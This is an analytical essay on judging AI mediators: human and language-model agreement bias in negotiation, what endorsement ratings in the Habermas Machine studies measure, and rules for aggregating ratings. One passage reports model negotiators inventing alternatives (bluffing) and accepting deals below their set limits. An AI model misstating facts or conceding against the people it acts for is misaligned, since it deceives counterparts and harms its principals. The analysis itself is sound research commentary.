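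Even the word "agreement" can affect people's choices. In *Agreement Attraction and Impasse Aversion* (2016), Tuncel, Mislin and colleagues asked people to choose between ways of splitting money with a stranger. The Association for Psychological Science's *Getting to Yes Is Easier Than Saying No* describes one experiment with 561 participants. A participant might choose between getting $35 while the stranger got $40, and getting $40 while the stranger got $36. When the options had neutral labels, participants chose the one that paid them less about 15 percent of the time. When the researchers labelled that option "Agreement" and the other "Impasse", participants chose it about 30 percent of the time.

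The effect also occurs outside anonymous games. *Negotiation Mistakes*, from Harvard's Program on Negotiation, describes another of the team's experiments, in which MBA students bargained face to face with their course grades at stake. In about 75 percent of the pairs that agreed, one student accepted a deal against their own economic interest.

People may reasonably accept less money to keep a friend or end a stressful argument, and an evaluator should count those benefits as part of the deal's value. But those benefits can't explain the result of the labelling experiment, where participants knew they would never hear from the stranger again and the payoffs were the same under both sets of labels.

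Researchers have recently tested language models for the same weakness, mostly as negotiators rather than mediators. *TERMS-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) had 13 models bargain over a price with a simulated opponent. Each model had a limit it was not supposed to cross. In 7,800 negotiations where no price could suit both sides, the models made only one deal. When a deal was possible, every model except GPT-4o mini, a small older model, reached one at least 95 percent of the time.

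Those high agreement rates hid large differences in how well the models did for their own side. The same 12 models captured between 52 and 69 percent of the available surplus. A crude rule that gave up 30 percent of the remaining distance to its limit with every offer agreed 99.9 percent of the time, as often as the best model, and captured only 39 percent. (With a single price to settle, most of what one side fails to capture goes to the other, so these are shares of the pie and not measures of joint gains.)

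Models did worse when the obstacle to a deal was something other than a number. Zhu and colleagues used a case in which a buyer needs complete freedom over how to use a site, while the seller will sell only if its current use continues. The two sides' price limits overlap, but no price can resolve the conflict over use. Of 232 models that negotiated the case six times against copies of themselves, 149 walked away every time. The other 83, more than a third, did not walk away in at least one of the six negotiations.

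Zhu and colleagues dropped the models that failed, but a few of the 13 in their main comparison still made deals below their walk-away values. Baidu's ERNIE 4.5 did so about 5 percent of the time. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the cause may be a "deal-closing bias". Bad arithmetic is at least as plausible, because the four models that did this most often also scored lowest on accurate calculation.

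Another possible cause is the way developers train models. Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, point out that training on human feedback tends to reward agreeable answers, which could lead a model to concede too early. They offer this as a possible explanation but have not demonstrated it. If it is correct, an AI mediator built on such a model might be reluctant to suggest that two people stop negotiating. The jersey experiment's instructions did not encourage such a suggestion either. They listed an impasse as a reason to step in, but did not list the case where a party is about to accept a deal worse than walking away.

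### When nobody knows the walk-away values

A mediator could reply that outsiders rarely know what the parties would get without a deal. The joiner's £700 is a guess that depends on the judge, the hearing date and the joiner's own patience. Zhang and colleagues know their negotiators' limits only because they set those limits themselves. Schweinsberg and colleagues note that in real negotiations, the range of deals both sides would accept is often hard to quantify. The mediator could therefore argue that a party's signature is the best available evidence that the deal beats the alternative, and that an evaluator who disagrees is guessing.

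Asking the parties helps, but their answers can be wrong. Some people bluff. In the bargaining experiments of *LLM Rationalis?* (2025), human negotiators invented an alternative 3 percent of the time, and two OpenAI models did so 5 and 7 percent of the time. Others are mistaken. Schweinsberg and colleagues review research showing that negotiators tend to confuse what is fair with what benefits them. If the joiner and the café owner both overrate their chances in court, a good settlement will look bad to both.

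AI may make it easier to learn the parties' priorities. The system in *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (2026), which helps people prepare for mediation, inferred their preferences with 36 percent less error than human mediators did. But that result comes from a single scenario, and a walk-away value is harder to infer than a preference because it can depend on things the party doesn't know. The café owner, for example, knows how much the shelves matter but not what a judge will decide.

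In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) told model negotiators what the other side wanted. The models understood this accurately but did not reliably use it to get better terms, and their final agreements depended heavily on the opening offers. An AI mediator's accurate summary of what each side wants is therefore weak evidence that the deal it proposes is good.

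The mediator's reply rules out precise scores for most real disputes, but an evaluator can still make rough checks. Before the session, the evaluator can privately ask each party for a low and a high estimate of what they would get without a deal. If the joiner answers £650 to £750, the £600 deal is bad by both estimates, the £775 deal is good by both, and a £700 deal could be either. For common kinds of claim, the evaluator can use the results of similar court cases instead of the party's own estimates.

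Test disputes allow a stricter check, because the evaluator can set the walk-away values and include some disputes in which no deal would help both sides. Zhang and colleagues report their negotiators' agreement rates separately for cases where a deal was possible and where it was not, and the same split would work for an AI mediator. A mediator that gets 95 percent agreement in both sets is not distinguishing good deals from bad ones.

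## What participants' endorsement ratings measure

A consensus statement has no walk-away value. People who reject a statement about the voting age don't lose a refund or end up in court, as they might if they rejected a settlement in a dispute. Evaluators therefore have no baseline for deciding whether the statement left participants better off, so they rely on endorsement ratings. But participants can rate a statement highly because they believe it, because it reports the group's views fairly, because they find it acceptable or because it reads well, and evaluators can't tell which from a single score.

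The Habermas Machine is a good system for working out what endorsement ratings measure, because its developers asked people several different questions about the same texts. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes the experiments, which involved 5,734 people in the UK. According to *Habermas Machine*, an online explainer of the work, the system has become the example people usually give of AI improving a group discussion.

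### How the machine writes a statement

Groups usually had five members and discussed three questions in about an hour. Each question went through these steps:

1. Each member has five minutes to write an opinion in private. The average opinion was 65 words long.
2. A language model reads all the opinions and drafts 16 candidate statements for the group.
3. A second, much smaller model, called a personalised reward model, predicts how each member would rank the 16 candidates. It does this by estimating how much a person who wrote a given opinion would agree with a given candidate.
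4. The system treats the predicted rankings as votes and runs a simulated election. The winning candidate becomes the machine's statement.
5. The system repeats this to produce several statements (normally four, according to the explainer). The members rate and rank them, and their real rankings decide which one wins.
6. Each member privately writes a critique of the winner. The machine drafts revised statements in the same way, and the members rate and rank those too.

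The members then choose between the best initial statement and the best revised one, and answer a short survey about their own views.

The developers of the Habermas Machine trained its drafting model and reward model on different kinds of approval. For an earlier version of the system, described in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022) asked people to rate each statement for agreement and for quality on separate seven-point scales. They trained the drafting model on statements with high quality scores and the reward model on the agreement scores. They chose not to select the drafting model's examples by agreement, so that it would keep proposing a variety of positions. The Habermas Machine kept roughly this division, although rankings replaced the agreement scores and quality ratings also had a secondary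 role in training the reward model.

The developers also tested versions of the system with parts removed. Tessler and colleagues recount in their 2026 paper that the reward model and simulated election contributed most to participants' endorsement. The system therefore selects the text it predicts people will say they agree with, and its endorsement ratings partly measure how accurate those predictions are.

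### How people rated the statements

To compare the machine with human mediators, the researchers recruited 75 groups of six and randomly chose one member of each to be the mediator. These mediators received training in writing group statements and earned a bonus each time the group preferred theirs, but they were not professionals. The other members saw one statement from the human and one from the machine, and preferred the machine's 56 percent of the time. This part of the study had no critique stage, so it compared first drafts.

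A preference between two statements is only relative, since somebody who dislikes both still has to put one first. For the endorsement rating, participants answer "do you personally agree with this statement?", so they can disagree with both. The machine's statements did better than those by human amateurs on this question too, but the advantage was modest. The odds ratio was 1.36, meaning that the odds of a rating above any given point on the scale were 36 percent higher. If someone had an even chance of answering "agree" or better to the human's statement, their chance for the machine's would be about 58 percent.

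Participants also rated the quality of the argument, regardless of their own opinion. The odds ratio for quality was 1.54, which would turn an even chance into about 61 percent. The difference between the two odds ratios may be due to chance, but the machine's advantage in quality was at least as clear as its advantage in agreement.

Some of the advantage came from length. The machine's statements averaged 126 words and the humans' 105, even though the researchers had tried in several pilot tests to get the humans to write more. Length affected the rankings, the endorsement ratings and the quality ratings. Tessler and colleagues report that the machine's statements still received higher endorsement after they controlled for length. Their main article reports this check only for endorsement, so the 56 percent figure may partly reflect a preference for longer statements. That preference may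 be reasonable, because a longer statement has room for more people's reasons.

The researchers also showed the statements to 155 people who had not taken part in the discussions. These outside raters found the machine's statements clearer, more informative, less illogical and better at capturing the majority's perspective. They also thought these statements were less likely to express the writer's own opinion. But they rated the two kinds of statement about equally on whether they summarised the opinions fairly, included the minority view or were polarising.

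The article's one-page summary nonetheless lists "perceived fairness" among the qualities that outside judges rated higher. The closest result in the article is about the writer's own opinion, but a mediator can keep personal views out of a statement and still summarise the group badly. The lack of a detectable difference doesn't prove that the human and machine statements were equally fair, but the study isn't evidence that an AI mediator summarises a group more fairly than a person does.

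The critiques provide better evidence that people responded to the content of the statements. In three sets of groups, members preferred the revised statement to the initial one between 64 and 68 percent of the time. They might have done so only because they had put in more work by then, so the researchers ran another 50 groups in which everyone wrote critiques. Members then ranked statements that a machine had generated, some with the critiques and some without. They ranked the statements that used the critiques higher, even after the researchers controlled for length.

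When Bakker and colleagues secretly left some members' opinions out of the machine's input, those members were more likely to disagree with the resulting statement. An endorsement rating therefore provides some information about whether a statement took the rater's opinion into account.

### Whether people changed their minds

Endorsing a statement is different from changing one's position. The researchers measured positions by asking people before and after the session how much they agreed with a short claim such as "Taxes are too high". They calculated each group's agreement as the difference between the percentages on the two sides. A group with 80 percent on one side and 20 percent on the other scores 60 points, and an evenly split group scores zero.

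Group agreement rose by about eight points on average. In one set of groups, the share with every member on the same side rose from 22.8 to 38.6 percent. In a group of five with nobody neutral, one person moving from the minority to the majority adds 40 points, so the average rise is what one such move in every five groups would produce if nobody else moved. The score doesn't measure strength of opinion, so it stays the same when a person goes from "strongly disagree" to "somewhat disagree".

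The researchers also tested the machine with a more representative group of 200 people, who matched the UK population on age, ethnicity, region and other characteristics. The participants discussed nine questions over three weekly sessions. Endorsement was about as high as before, and group agreement rose again. On five questions, there was some evidence that opinion shifted in the same direction across groups. Support for reducing the prison population, for example, rose from 60 to 75 percent, but views on Brexit did not change.

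In 75 further groups, members read and rated one another's opinions without any group statement, and their agreement did not change. This supports the claim that a mediated statement does more to produce convergence than exposure to other views does. The article's summary says these participants "directly exchanged views", but they could not reply to one another.

Real conversation can also bring people together. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026), participants prepared in one of three ways and then talked in groups. The distance between the most extreme opinions in a group shrank during the discussion in all three conditions, and it shrank most among people who had prepared by reflecting with an AI. Human mediators may also be able to bring people together as the Habermas Machine does. In an exploratory analysis, Tessler and colleagues found similar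 convergence when the human mediator's statement beat the machine's.

Convergence can come from careful thought or from steering by the AI, so it isn't necessarily a good sign. The self-reflection researchers don't treat a change of belief as good or bad in itself for this reason. Tessler and colleagues looked for steering by checking whether groups moved towards the side the machine's statements favoured, and found no evidence that they did.

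They also found that the more a person endorsed the final statement, the more that person's later position reflected the original views of others in the group. They suggest that a good statement allowed people to shift, but people who were already open to the others' views could also have found the statement easier to endorse.

In the survey at the end of each question, people reported that their view had moved closer to the group's in 30 percent of cases and had not changed in 60 percent. Yet in 67 percent of cases, they chose the final group statement over their own original opinion as the best expression of what they now thought. So in at least 27 percent of cases, a person reported no change of view but still preferred the group's text to their own.

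Good writing may explain much of participants' endorsement. People had five minutes to write their own opinions, while the machine produced a polished text about twice as long. Some statements may also have been broad enough for people to accept without changing their minds.

### Four meanings of a high rating

Bakker and colleagues give an example of how much a rating can leave out. Three people answered the question "Should we lower the speed limit on roads?" Two thought the limits were mostly fine, although one of them wanted lower limits in built-up areas. The third wanted lower limits to reduce pollution, fuel use and deaths. The machine's statement called the current limits appropriate, asked for stricter enforcement near places such as schools, and proposed teaching drivers how speeding affects fuel efficiency and pollution.

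Suppose the third person gives this statement six out of seven. They might have come to believe that the current limits are right. Or they might still want lower limits but rate the statement highly because they think it reports the group's views accurately, that stricter enforcement is better than nothing, or that the statement is well argued. A council planning its road policy would want to know which explanation is correct, because only in the first case has the person stopped wanting lower limits.

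The Habermas Machine study had questions for three of these four meanings:

| What a high rating might mean | Closest question in the study | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "I hold this view" | Do you personally agree with this statement? | Machine ahead of human mediators, odds ratio 1.36 |
| "This is a fair summary" | Outside raters' judgement of whether it summarises the opinions fairly | No detectable difference |
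| "I can live with this" | None | – |
| "This is well written" | Quality of the argument, regardless of your own opinion | Machine ahead, odds ratio 1.54 |

The position ratings from before and after the session are a useful check on the first row. If someone strongly endorses a statement that the limits are right but still wants them lowered, their endorsement probably didn't mean "I hold this view". The rankings don't belong in any one row. Participants were told to rank statements by how much they agreed with them, but the statements' length affected the results, so the rankings probably also reflect how the statements were written.

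A fair summary can also differ from a consensus, as Bakker and colleagues point out. A summary has to be accurate, while a consensus has to win the agreement of the particular people in the group. In a discussion of compulsory voting described in the explainer, the machine's statement included a proposal, which no participant had suggested, that the government should encourage turnout without coercion. Adding it is a mistake in a summary, but it may have been the most useful sentence in the statement as a proposal.

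"I can live with this" is the meaning closest to what mediators usually aim for, but the study has no question for it. People often accept a group decision they would not have made themselves. A question about personal agreement will miss some of this acceptance, because an honest person who disagrees but would go along with the group should answer "disagree".

### Whether agreement is the right goal

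Some theorists of deliberation doubt that evaluators should look for high endorsement. Palomo Hernández (2025), in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, argues that the Habermas Machine's design treats agreement as the necessary end of a discussion. The machine cannot finish without a group statement or conclude that the members' positions are irreconcilable.

An election among 16 candidate statements produces a winner even if every member of the group would reject all 16, so the procedure cannot end in an impasse. An organiser can partly fix this by deciding in advance that a statement fails if, for example, fewer than four of the five members agree with it. The group could then finish without a consensus, and the organiser could report how often that happened.

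A threshold would not satisfy Palomo Hernández, who mainly objects to making agreement the aim. The machine is named after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed, in its designers' words, that "agreement will emerge" when rational people deliberate under ideal conditions. Palomo Hernández thinks the designers have misread Habermas. On this account, he holds that people in a discussion must be open to agreement but need not reach it, and he has called consensus "unattainable". The important thing is that they test one another's claims and can reopen any decision later.

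Volpe (2025), in *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?*, accepts that AI can benefit deliberation but sees problems with machine-generated consensus, including what kind of agreement it produces and whose moral views it includes. Zaghouani (2026), in *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs*, summarises Volpe's argument as a conflict between optimising for consensus and people's autonomy in communicating, and credits Volpe with the point that participants must be able to challenge how a system represents them. The Habermas Machine's critique stage lets participants do this to some extent, and the experiment with 50 groups suggests that their critiques made a difference, but they could not see which of their words had shaped which parts of the statement.

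The developers had already partly replied in the 2024 article. They wrote that a group statement need not express a single view, and that people may endorse it as the outcome of a fair process, reflecting a kind of "settled disagreement". Their 2026 paper uses the term "meta-consensus" for a related idea, in which people accept an outcome as legitimate without fully agreeing with its content. The developers also don't intend a statement to end the debate.

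This reply is a reasonable defence of the machine's purpose, because many groups need a text they can work from, and they can keep arguing afterwards. It is weaker as an interpretation of the ratings, because the researchers asked people whether they personally agreed with the statement, not whether they accepted it as the outcome of a fair process. If people answered the question as written, the ratings are not evidence of meta-consensus. If many of them meant "I accept this as fair", there was less shared belief than the ratings suggest. The reply works best for a statement that describes a disagreement, since everyone can personally agree that the group is divided. It works less well for one that begins "We believe that speed limits are currently appropriate".

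Even high endorsement ratings can't settle two other objections, because participants rate only the statements they see, on the questions they are given. A language model generated the discussion questions from examples the designers had written, and the designers removed any that they thought might provoke offensive comments. Palomo Hernández argues that a political community should set its own agenda, but concedes that people could use the machine on questions they had chosen themselves. Palomo Hernández is also suspicious of Google's commercial interest in making AI look good for democracy.

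### What is lost when people don't talk to each other

Participants in the Habermas Machine experiments never spoke to one another. Palomo Hernández counts only four points at which they contributed to the statement, twice by writing and twice by evaluating what the machine wrote. In Palomo Hernández's view, the machine takes people's preferences as given and adds them up, whereas deliberation should help people work out what their preferences ought to be.

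People reported moving towards the group in 30 percent of cases, so the claim about fixed preferences is too strong. But they moved after reading AI-generated text, without having to defend their own reasons or answer anyone else's. If deliberation means exchanging reasons with other people, the experiments included none, however high the ratings were.

The philosopher of technology Henrik Skaug Sætra makes a similar objection in *Computation and Deliberation*, an essay on the Association for Computing Machinery's BLOG@CACM. Sætra asks readers to imagine people isolated in pods, making policy by interacting only with the machine. He argues that the most meaningful democratic work happens in the friction that such a system removes, because disagreement and emotion help people understand what others value. Sætra complains that the study did not measure respect, trust or empathy between participants,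 so readers can't tell whether it found real engagement or an "illusion of consensus".

The developers, Tessler and colleagues, acknowledged in 2026 that private mediation does little to build trust and empathy. They also see advantages in privacy, since people who write alone have less reason to say what others want to hear. They consider it an open empirical question whether personal relationships affect the quality of a proposal or how long people stand by it. They also cite surveys from the 2024 study, in which participants usually felt they had influenced the outcome and frequently reported learning about other viewpoints.

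Those surveys answer only some of Sætra's questions. A person can learn what opponents think and respect them no more than before. Someone can also feel they have learned about the other side but be unable to state its case. An evaluator could test for this gap by asking people to write the strongest argument for the opposing view and having those who hold that view judge the result.

Evidence could therefore settle only part of the objection about isolation. Researchers could randomly assign groups to the Habermas Machine or to a live discussion with a human facilitator, then compare trust, respect and understanding as well as endorsement. If the machine did equally well on all of them, Sætra's practical worry would be much weaker, but someone who thinks citizens owe one another a direct answer would still object.

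AI can also support a discussion without replacing it or aiming at agreement. *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (2025) reports experiments in which small groups talked for ten minutes and a bot introduced arguments that nobody had raised. As the title indicates, the researchers judged the bot by the range of arguments in the discussion. An endorsement rating would not measure that benefit, and a group that hears more arguments might agree less.

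### Better questions to ask

An evaluator who wants to know whether people would accept a statement should ask them directly, for example, "Would you accept this as the group's position, even if it is not exactly your own?" The evaluator should also explain what will happen to the statement. In the Habermas Machine experiments, endorsing a statement had no consequences for participants. The 2026 paper asks whether people would take part in good faith if real political decisions were at stake. A person might endorse a statement on road safety in a survey but refuse to let the council act on it.

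Evaluators can measure fairness by asking each member a question such as "Does this statement represent what you wrote?" It is worth asking outside raters too, because they have no stake in the result, although members know their own opinions better. Dropouts can distort endorsement ratings as well as agreement rates. In the compulsory voting example, the one person who still disagreed at the end had skipped the critique stage. Evaluators should report how many people dropped out and what positions they started with.

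Sætra also raises the possibility that people judge identical words differently when they think a machine wrote them. Participants in the Habermas Machine experiments knew that an algorithm generated the group statements. They may have seen it as neutral and been more willing to agree, or they may have distrusted it. Researchers could measure the effect by randomly splitting a group in half and showing both halves the same statement, labeled as AI-written for one half and human-written for the other.

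Zaghouani proposes scoring the text as well as asking people about it. The proposed score is:

Score = α × endorsement + β × coverage + γ × diversity − δ × erasure

Coverage measures how closely the statement's clauses match each main group of opinions. Diversity does the same for minority opinions, and erasure is a penalty for leaving out important critiques. Participants and facilitators would agree on limits for the four weights (α, β, γ and δ) before the discussion begins. Zaghouani has not yet tested the proposal. Because it measures coverage by text similarity, a statement can score well by mentioning an argument while rejecting its conclusion. For example, the speed limit statement mentions pollution and fuel efficiency but rejects the position of the person who raised them.

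The people in the group have to answer the endorsement questions themselves, whatever those questions are. *Habermolt* (2026) describes a system in which AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf, because reading, writing and coming back to a discussion takes more time than many people have. But a representative's approval may be a poor guide to the person's own. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026) used language models to stand in for the members of real groups working on a logic puzzle. All the members ended up with the same answer in 24 percent of the human groups, compared with 86 percent of the groups using one model and 96 percent of those using another. Counting only the people who submitted an answer raised the human figure to 52 percent. The gap may be different for consensus statements, because political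 questions, unlike logic puzzles, usually have no correct answer. But until someone has measured it, evaluators should not treat simulated endorsements as a substitute for real ones.

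## How individual endorsements are added up

Suppose five people rate two statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Four give statement A a 7 and one gives it a 1, while all five give statement B a 5. The rule for combining these ratings determines which statement the group endorsed more.

| Rule | A | B | Winner | What the rule rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average rating | 5.8 | 5.0 | A | Total enthusiasm |
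| Majority preference | 4 people | 1 person | A | More people preferring it, however slightly |
| Product of the ratings | 2,401 | 3,125 | B | Enthusiasm, with extra weight on low ratings |
| Lowest rating | 1 | 5 | B | Having no strong opponent |
| Share rating it 5 or more | 80% | 100% | B | Wide acceptance, however lukewarm |

Either choice can be reasonable. A campaign that needs keen supporters might prefer A, while five housemates writing a rule they all have to follow would probably do better with B. But a developer who can choose how to combine the ratings after seeing them can make either statement win, so an evaluator should ask when the developer made that choice.

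### Averages and the worst-off person

The choice of rule entered this line of research with the Habermas Machine's predecessor. Bakker and colleagues predicted how much each member would agree with a candidate statement, then combined the predictions with a formula from welfare economics:

W = [(u₁^(1−α) + … + uₙ^(1−α)) / n]^(1/(1−α))

Here u is a member's predicted agreement, n is the number of members, and α sets how strongly the rule penalizes inequality. When α is 0, the formula gives the ordinary average. When α is 1, the formula needs a separate definition, which ranks statements by the product of the scores. As α grows, low scores count for more, until only the lowest one matters. This extreme is called the Rawlsian rule, after the philosopher John Rawls, who argued for judging arrangements by how they treat the worst-off person. In the example above, the winner switches from A to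 B when α reaches about 0.8.

Bakker and colleagues then tested whether the choice of rule affected people's actual ratings. Participants rated statements selected by the average, the product or the lowest of the predicted scores. Selecting by the lowest score, the Rawlsian rule, is meant to protect the least satisfied member, but it did not raise the lowest ratings. In the only comparison that differed reliably from chance, statements selected by the average received higher lowest ratings than those selected by the Rawlsian rule.

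The researchers think this happened partly because selecting by the average already raised the lowest ratings. Prediction errors may also have contributed. The Rawlsian rule relies on a single prediction for each statement, so one error can change the winner, whereas averaging partly cancels errors out.

In the same experiments, on questions that had divided the group beforehand, every member rated a statement from the main model "somewhat agree" or higher 41 percent of the time. This figure is easier to interpret than a mean rating and is a better guide to how often the system found a consensus.

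### Ranked voting

Adding up ratings assumes that one person's 5 means the same as another's. It also rewards exaggeration. Suppose three people rate statement C 5, 5 and 3, and statement D 4, 4 and 4. C has the higher average. The third person slightly prefers D, and can make it win by rating C 1 and D 7 instead.

Tessler and colleagues raise both problems in their 2026 paper. The Habermas Machine avoids them by counting rankings, so a slight preference counts as much as a strong one. People can still misreport their rankings, but they can't gain extra weight by exaggerating how strongly they feel.

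The machine combines the rankings using the Schulze method, which compares every pair of statements and counts how many people prefer each. If one statement beats all the others, it wins. Sometimes no statement does, because the results form a circle, with P beating Q, Q beating R and R beating P. The method then compares chains of victories, each only as strong as its narrowest victory. The winner is a statement whose strongest chain to each rival is at least as strong as the rival's strongest chain back.

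The drawback of ignoring strength of feeling is that the fifth person's rating of 1 for statement A becomes a second place, just as a 4 would have, and A wins by four votes to one.

The ballots in the simulated election are a reward model's predictions, so an equal vote does little for a person whose preferences the model gets wrong. Tessler and colleagues warn that language models may be less accurate for people who write in non-standard English or another language, and suggest letting participants see and correct the predictions. An evaluator could also ask the developer for the model's accuracy in each group of users, since the overall figure can hide lower accuracy for some groups.

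### How minorities fared in the Habermas Machine's statements

Although the Schulze method favours majorities, the machine's statements did not simply repeat the majority's view. In the 2024 study, Tessler and colleagues used software that turns a text into a list of 768 numbers. From these numbers, they placed every opinion and group statement on a line running from "disagree" to "agree". They then estimated the minority's weight, w, in the group statements:

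statement = (1 − w) × majority opinion + w × minority opinion

The minority made up 29 percent of the group on average, and its weight was 0.29 in the initial statements and 0.36 after the critiques. If the majority stood at +10 on the line and the minority at −10, the initial statement would be at +4.2 and the revised one at +2.8. The researchers suggest that the first statement appealed to the majority, which prompted the minority to object, and that the revision reflected those objections.

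These weights describe the wording of the statements, not how satisfied the minority was. The wording is also an imperfect guide to people's positions, since the place of a person's written opinion on the line correlated at 0.64 with that person's own rating of the issue. A statement could fall at a fair point between the two sides and still leave out the minority's reasons.

The majority side grew in 29 to 32 percent of rounds, and the minority side grew in 20 to 26 percent. If everyone had been equally likely to change sides, the minority would have grown more often, because the majority has more members who could switch.

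The average weight is also a poor guide to how any single group treated its minority. Every group might have given its minority a proportionate share, or half the groups might have ignored the minority while the other half gave it a weight of 0.58. The average would be 0.29 in either case. In a group of five where everyone takes a side, a minority is either one person (20 percent) or two (40 percent), so no such group has a 29 percent minority.

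### Letting a minority block what it most opposes

Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, make the same criticism of the average and argue for a guarantee that holds in every group. They propose the proportional veto core, an idea from the economist Hervé Moulin, which gives each subgroup blocking power in proportion to its size. A subgroup with a share t of the participants can block a statement if its members all prefer the same set of candidates to it, and that set contains more than 1 − t of all candidates. For example, 30 percent of the participants can block a statement if they all rank the same 71 percent of the candidates above it.

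The protection this gives depends on the number of candidates. If the Habermas Machine used this rule in its simulated election, one member of a group of five could block a statement if they preferred at least 13 of the 16 candidates to it, so they could block the three they liked least. When the members themselves rank four statements, one member alone could not block any, but two could block a statement they both ranked last.

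The rule can even work against the least satisfied person. If A and B are the only candidates, the dissenter prefers only half of the candidates to A, but would need to prefer more than 80 percent to block A. The other four need only more than 20 percent to block B, so A wins. Protecting every individual would require judging each statement by its lowest rating instead, which in effect gives each person a veto over anything they strongly dislike. But one stubborn or dishonest person can then defeat a statement that everyone else wants.

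To find a statement that no subgroup can block, Chooi and colleagues generate many candidates and ask a randomly chosen person to strike out the one they like least. They repeat this with other randomly chosen people until one statement is left. With high probability, that statement approximately meets the no-blocking condition, and the number of candidates needed does not grow with the population.

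How the candidates are generated matters as much as the voting. Chooi and colleagues imagine a language model that writes 99 neutral statements and one that insults a minority. If people see the neutral statements as interchangeable, the Schulze method picks the insult if a slight majority prefers it. Under the veto rule, even a small minority can block the insult, because they prefer the other 99 percent of the candidates. But if 90 percent of the candidates favoured the majority, a 30 percent minority could not block them by preferring the other 10 percent. The veto rule's guarantee is fair only if the participants would accept how the system generates candidates.

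### What comparisons of methods have found

Chooi and colleagues also compared voting rules on six political topics. For each topic, GPT-5 mini wrote a statement for each of 100 simulated voters with different backgrounds, then ranked all the statements from each voter's point of view. Each rule chose a winner using only a random sample of 20 voters and 20 statements. The researchers scored the winner by how far the strongest subgroup exceeded the threshold for blocking it, so zero is the best score.

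On abortion, a version of the veto rule averaged 0.0008 and the Schulze method 0.011, where lower is better. Picking the statement with the most first places averaged 0.087, worse than picking one at random (0.061). The choice of rule mattered much less on trust in institutions, where every rule averaged below 0.013. The comparison favours the veto rule because the score measures the guarantee that rule is designed to provide. Even so, the Schulze method missed that guarantee by an average of only about one percentage point on abortion, so its bias towards majorities did little harm in these simulations.

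The researchers also had a language model write a common-ground statement without a vote. This worked fairly well for a mixed population. But when all the simulated voters were conservatives and the model knew only the topic, its abortion statements scored 0.28, compared with 0.18 for random ones and 0.001 for the veto rule. Without a vote, nobody can check how an AI mediator weighs people's views against one another.

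*Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (Blair and Larson, 2025) instead builds fairness into the writing, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It represents each member by a language model, Llama 3.1 8B, prompted with that member's opinion. Its best method, beam search, keeps the four most promising partial statements at each step and extends them. It scores each partial statement by the lowest likelihood that any member's model assigns it, and so aims for what economists call egalitarian welfare, the welfare of the worst-off person.

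The measure of success was egalitarian perplexity. For a statement of L tokens, it is:

max over members i of exp(−(1/L) × Σ log pᵢ(token))

Here pᵢ is the probability that member i's model gives each token, given the text before it. A lower score means a better fit with the worst-off member. Beam search averaged 2.87, choosing the best of four ordinary drafts averaged 6.35, a prompted version of the Habermas Machine averaged 9.67, and the original machine's statements averaged 15.69. A score of 2.87 means that the worst-off member's model gave each token a typical probability of about 35 percent, compared with about 6 percent for a score of 15.69.

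No people rated these statements. The same Llama model wrote the new statements and scored them, and beam search optimised the measure used for the comparison. A different, older model had written the original machine's statements, which Blair and Larson acknowledge may explain their poor score. The test also covered only three discussions. When the researchers checked a similar likelihood measure against 42 real people's ratings of statements about abortion, they called the correlation "somewhat low". The results show that the search is good at lowering perplexity, but not whether the least satisfied person would like the statements any better.

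*Habermolt* covers the largest range of designs, comparing ten ways of producing a consensus statement from the opinions that AI representatives wrote for their users. Two language models, GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, judged the results in ten deliberations. For representativeness, they read each user's profile and opinion, then chose between the method's statement and a baseline that a model had written in one go. For actionability, they rated from 1 to 5 how close the statement was to a policy that someone could implement.

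| Method | Representativeness: GPT / Claude | Actionability: GPT / Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Schulze method on the representatives' rankings | 0.62 / 0.93 | 2.2 / 1.5 |
| Bradley–Terry model on the same rankings | 0.57 / 0.88 | 2.3 / 1.6 |
| One draft, with an instruction to be specific | 0.26 / 0.87 | 3.9 / 2.9 |

The Bradley–Terry model estimates a strength for each statement from all the pairwise preferences. Replacing the Schulze method with it barely changed the scores, whereas telling a model to be specific changed actionability a great deal. Bakker and colleagues also found that changing the aggregation rule made no reliable difference with real people. A rule can only select from the candidate statements, so it has little effect when they are similar.

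The developers conclude that representativeness and actionability trade off, but the evidence comes mostly from one judge, GPT. GPT rated the specific draft as more representative of users than the baseline in 26 percent of its clear verdicts, compared with 87 percent for Claude. The users did not rate the statements, so there is no way to tell which judge was more accurate.

Evaluators have good reason to distrust language models as judges of opinion summaries. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) compared the models' judgements with those of people who had written an opinion on the same question, and the correlations never exceeded 0.4. A small model trained on people's judgements did better, but reached only about 0.48.

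### What to publish besides the average

The most useful addition is the number of people who gave each rating from 1 to 7. Anyone can then apply a different rule and see whether the winner changes. For statement A, these counts show that the average of 5.8 comes from four enthusiasts and one firm opponent. Developers should also keep each person's ratings linked across statements, because separate counts for each statement don't show how many people preferred A to B.

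The lowest rating is worth reporting separately, but it is comparable only between groups of the same size. If each person has a 5 percent chance of giving a 1, at least one person will do so in 23 percent of groups of five and in more than 99 percent of groups of a hundred. For large groups, the share of people who gave a 1 or 2 is more informative.

Averages can easily hide the ratings of people who started out in the minority. Splitting ratings by prior position shows whether the statement satisfied them. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* had 18 language models summarise 1,000 opinions on US tariff policy. On a scale from 0 to 1, the trained judge scored the summaries up to 0.08 lower for how well they represented people who thought their view differed from most Americans' than for others. The gap was about 0.02 on a question about how AI changes people's lives.

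Evaluators have to say in advance whom they count as a minority. The same researchers also used software to find opinions that were unusual in content, and summaries generally represented these less well too. Fewer than a tenth of the people in either minority belonged to both, because some people with common views felt alone in holding them and some with rare views did not know they were rare. For a consensus statement, the simplest choice is to ask everyone's position on the issue before the discussion and group the ratings by the answers.

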